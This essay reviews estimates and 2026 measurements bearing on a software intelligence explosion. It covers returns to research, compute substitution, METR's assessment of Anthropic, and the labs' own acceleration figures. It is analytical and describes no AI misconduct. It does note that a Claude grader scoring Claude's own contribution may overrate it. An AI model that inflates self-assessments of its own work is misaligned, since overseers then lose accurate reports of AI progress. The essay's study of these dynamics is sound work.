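Eth and Davidson use Epoch AI's estimates of r, which have central values of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures omit improvements made after a model's main training and abilities that earlier models lacked entirely, so Eth and Davidson first adopt a range of 1 to 4. Adjusting for either omission could double r, but there is little evidence for the size of either adjustment. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2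 to allow for fixed compute, and put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays constant and people do not intervene.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measure research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide. They run from 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the language model interval lies entirely above 1.

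Paper counts are a poor measure of effort because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimate r from OpenAI's staff and compute. On a logarithmic scale, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, compute spending by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96. This estimate ignores academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

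Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and 1−φ averages 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a current doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months, at which point a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

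The calculation assumes that labour alone can drive progress, ignoring limits on compute and data. This assumption matters more than the exact date. The calculation also relies on a surprisingly high λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually cap λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, which leaves out the initial boost from adding millions of researchers.

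### Whether labour can replace compute

All these estimates come from a period when labs were rapidly adding chips as well as staff, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the larger experiments they could run. Aschenbrenner reports a version of this objection from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading labs, and Bradbury attributes this to their lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics work on other problems and do not know the labs' methods. Both explanations are plausible, so the example is only weak evidence for either.

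Growth models represent the problem by making research effort depend on both labour and compute for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion on fixed compute depends on which side of 1 it falls:

- If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute, and r > 1 remains the condition.
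- If σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but r must be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which brings all their estimates below 1.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, meaning that discoveries make further discoveries easier. A fixed human workforce would then produce an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

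Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the labs shifted strongly towards it, as we would expect if they can easily substitute compute for researchers. Their estimate is 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms do not help, because they reduce the cost of experiments and of the largest training runs by the same proportion.

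The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Other evidence on what researchers can learn from small experiments is mixed. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Henry Josephson's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, offers some support for both sides. A small experiment was enough to discover it, since its inventors trained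 the original on eight chips in a few days. But that experiment could not show how much the design would matter, because its advantage over older designs is small at that scale and large at the scale of current models.

Even a σ below 1 could allow a large temporary acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight and λ is 1, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives 2 at σ = 0.5, 32 at 0.83 and 512 at 0.9. Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration would need a σ of at least 0.77. The speed-up would fade as discoveries got harder, but a lab could make years' worth of progress before then. Whitfill and Wu's condition is therefore a stronger argument against endless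 acceleration than against the single year of acceleration that Aschenbrenner described.

### More researchers and better ones

Most of these models treat a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely produce coherent text, would be of little use. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

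An explosion in his model requires returns above 1 on both measures. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI finishes its own tasks quickly, but the tasks that people still do hold up the research. If only capability improves fast enough, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the effective number of automated researchers does not grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research.

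For efficiency, Tadepalli divides annual growth of 0.92, on a logarithmic scale, by growth in research staff of 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, he uses measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. He estimates that each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. After he removes the part of the trend due to growing compute, the returns are 3.45. This is well above the threshold, but he assumes that the 96 METR tasks he used have roughly the same mix of lengths as AI research.

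Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He cautions that this figure is not a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. In another 37%, efficiency was the only factor too low for an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The most relevant single measurement, the falling amount of compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, shows growth of 1.17 a year. Used alone, it would raise the efficiency returns to 1.36. It comes from a small number of openly available models, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training.

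His model counts the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute used for experiments and training. Its elasticity of 0.61 describes how easily one research task can replace another, so it is not comparable with Whitfill and Wu's σ. If large experiments are essential, some of the simulated explosions would stall.

### The time each round takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and waiting for each new model could slow AI progress. Eth and Davidson reply that labs could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Labs could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI up to about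 three times as long.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows why the length of a round of improvement matters. The standard equation assumes that each improvement immediately contributes to further improvement, which is why software quality reaches infinity after 55 months in the example above. In practice, an AI has to complete one round before the next can benefit. If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite gain, so software quality cannot become infinite in that time, however quickly the gains grow.

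Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. He expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, then settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and level off as AI approaches some limit. This removes the mathematical singularity, but growth could still be far too fast for people to follow. If each round took a month and doubled the quality of the software, the software would improve 4,096-fold in a year.

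Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion would be harder to recognize from early data. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, the standard equation would imply that growth was heading towards infinity, but the same figures also fit a process that never reaches infinity. He suggests requiring leading labs to report how long their rounds of improvement take.

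## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

A large speed-up in AI research may not sustain itself. In the simplest case of the growth equation, λ and r are both 1. Suppose that research effort and software efficiency each triple every year, and an AI tool then permanently doubles what every researcher gets done. Progress is twice as fast at first, but only 20% faster than before a year later, because researchers have worked through the easier discoveries sooner. To keep the doubled pace, the help from AI has to keep growing. For an intelligence explosion, that growth also has to come from improvements that AI itself made, rather than from the chips and staff that labs keep adding.

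During 2026, the leading labs and an outside evaluator published figures on how AI is speeding up AI research. Most concern the size of the speed-up, and none directly measures r.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR published the most detailed of these, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

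METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Later internal models do not fit that pattern.

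The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that its competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Only the first explanation would weaken the main finding. Epoch AI also looked for acceleration across developers by fitting several growth curves to four measures of capability, and found it in three of the measures.

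AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial pick-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is responsible for about 40% of current progress there.

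Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

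Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report came out two weeks before Anthropic planned to list its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A finding of rapid progress might well please investors. But Anthropic's own public estimate in August was lower than METR's, so the company had not been promoting the larger number.

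### What Anthropic said about its threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

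Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that did not double the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below a doubling and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

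Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended S-1 on 10 November said it had done so. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said its observations of current models were not the reason. Because the policy counts expected acceleration, Anthropic could meet the threshold without withdrawing its August estimate. The announcement therefore amounts to a forecast that AI will double the pace of progress. Anthropic did not announce that its models could do research without people, or that each speed-up was now producing a larger one. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the observed pace was already enough to meet the threshold.

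### The labs' own figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated AI's part in it on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the task from high-level instructions while people supervise.

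By this method, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Using a separate grader guards against some errors, but two copies of Claude may both tend to overrate what Claude does.

A bigger difficulty is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% represented staff time and Claude reduced that time to zero, with nothing else changed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Most of any larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which Claude and people collaborate, which the 26% figure does not cover.

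OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that agents working without human help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

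OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company judges success. An AI classifier reads records of the agents' work, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out cases with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so a success rate of 46% does not mean that agents can do 46% of research. These choices could bias the rate upward, because researchers avoid giving agents hopeless tasks, or downward, because they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

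According to OpenAI's September report, agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour by mid-August. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Staff were running more experiments per person than ever before, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. It does not expect the overall pace of research to keep up with these measures, because the tasks that agents do worst will increasingly hold up the rest.

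Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up and found no significant one, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Yet in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

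These two statements conflict less than they seem to. As discoveries get harder, AI may be supplying part of the extra effort needed to keep the trend straight. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant models that came after the October data. Still, the October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while his remark is one executive's explanation of his own products' success.

### Why faster work can be an illusion

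People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on some real software tasks but not on others. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date because the tools have changed enormously. METR (2026) tried to update it, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The people and tasks in the new study were therefore probably not typical. METR also could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up, and after talking with participants METR thought AI was likely to be helping more than in early 2025, but it called the data very weak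 evidence for the size of the change.

The original trial gave reason to distrust self-reports, and that still applies. In March 2026 the median respondent to an Anthropic staff survey reported producing four times as much with AI, and Cotra cites informal reports of about twelve times from staff using newer internal models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as having staff who, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. Redwood thought this very unlikely. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, it objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about risk.

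Counting code avoids relying on opinions but creates another problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what it might imply for research. His simplest model is

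U = M^β

where M is the increase in code output, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in a researcher's total output. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8. This assumes no help at all with anything except code.

Kwa found that U hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking of ideas, because researchers adjust their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they spend less time coding and more on other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than twenty times as productive for output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough. In both cases, U is between about 2.75 and 3.07. Allowing AI to help more with unimportant code than with important code lowers U to between 2.3 and 2.7.

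The estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code is worth what it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, eightfold output is really about 4.4-fold, and U falls to around 2. Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. One reader of Kwa's analysis described something similar in product development, where a team could test more ideas with AI but found good ones about as often as before.

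AI research also depends on compute, so it speeds up by less than U, even if U is correct. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up equals the increase in labour raised to the power 0.55, with compute's contribution counted separately. Under this rule, a U of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling its speed requires a U of 3.5.

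Cotra worked in the opposite direction, using METR's doubling in the pace of progress to estimate how much more productive researchers had become. Part of progress comes from larger training runs, so for the overall pace to double, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally to better algorithms, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Discoveries also became harder during a year of faster progress, which raises her estimate to about ten. She stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Her estimate is for a later date than Kwa's and covers more than coding, but the gap between 2.8 and 10 still shows that the available data only loosely constrain the answer.

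Cotra's last step also matters for whether the process can sustain itself. Human staff are growing at about the same rate as before, so a doubled pace that lasts a year implies that AI's contribution has been rising throughout. This rise would be expected early in an intelligence explosion, but it would also happen if the models were improving mainly because Anthropic trained them on more chips.

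### Naam against Patel

In September, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback is five to ten times too weak for an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction comparison, where k has to reach 1, that would mean a k of 0.1 to 0.2. Every hundred improvements that people made would then lead to only 11 to 25 more, so progress would be a little faster but would not run away.

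METR's findings, published less than six weeks later, help estimate the size of that feedback. In a steady chain reaction, k equals the share of all improvements that earlier improvements caused. If AI is responsible for about 40% of current progress at Anthropic, k is roughly 0.4, which is short of 1 by a factor of 2.5. METR's low and high figures for the speed-up, 1.3 and 3, put k between 0.18 and 0.53, so Naam's range holds only at the low end.

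This conversion is crude. It overstates k by counting all of AI's help as feedback, including help from abilities that came from larger training runs, and it understates k by ignoring the delay before a new model starts contributing to research.

METR's assessment does not refute Naam's broader conclusion, as summarized by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that an explosion is not imminent. A k of 0.4 is still well below 1. METR measured a speed-up at one company over one year, mostly on tasks with clear answers, and Google DeepMind had reported no comparable change. The public evidence does not show whether k will rise as AI takes over more of the work or stay where it is because experiments need chips.

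The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the speedup to rise very quickly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) begins with METR's doubling and the labs' own figures, but its main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2024 AI models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They did it by searching persistently and combining ideas from distant fields. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that the models solved the problem without that ability.

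Patel then argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theory, whereas AI labs mostly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone knows why. His example is the transformer, whose central mechanism, attention, was identified well before the 2017 paper. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining known ideas. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. A single year would then bring so much progress that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

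The analogy is convincing for finding ideas but much less so for testing them. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation, while testing a training method takes chips and time. Patel's forecast therefore depends on labour substituting fairly well for compute, and the estimates of σ don't establish whether it does.

Some readers also said the essay didn't match their experience. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addressed a comment from someone who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what the essay described. Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, as he had been arguing for a year and a half. An automated researcher would presumably need some of those abilities too, since much of what a good researcher knows comes from months of watching experiments fail.
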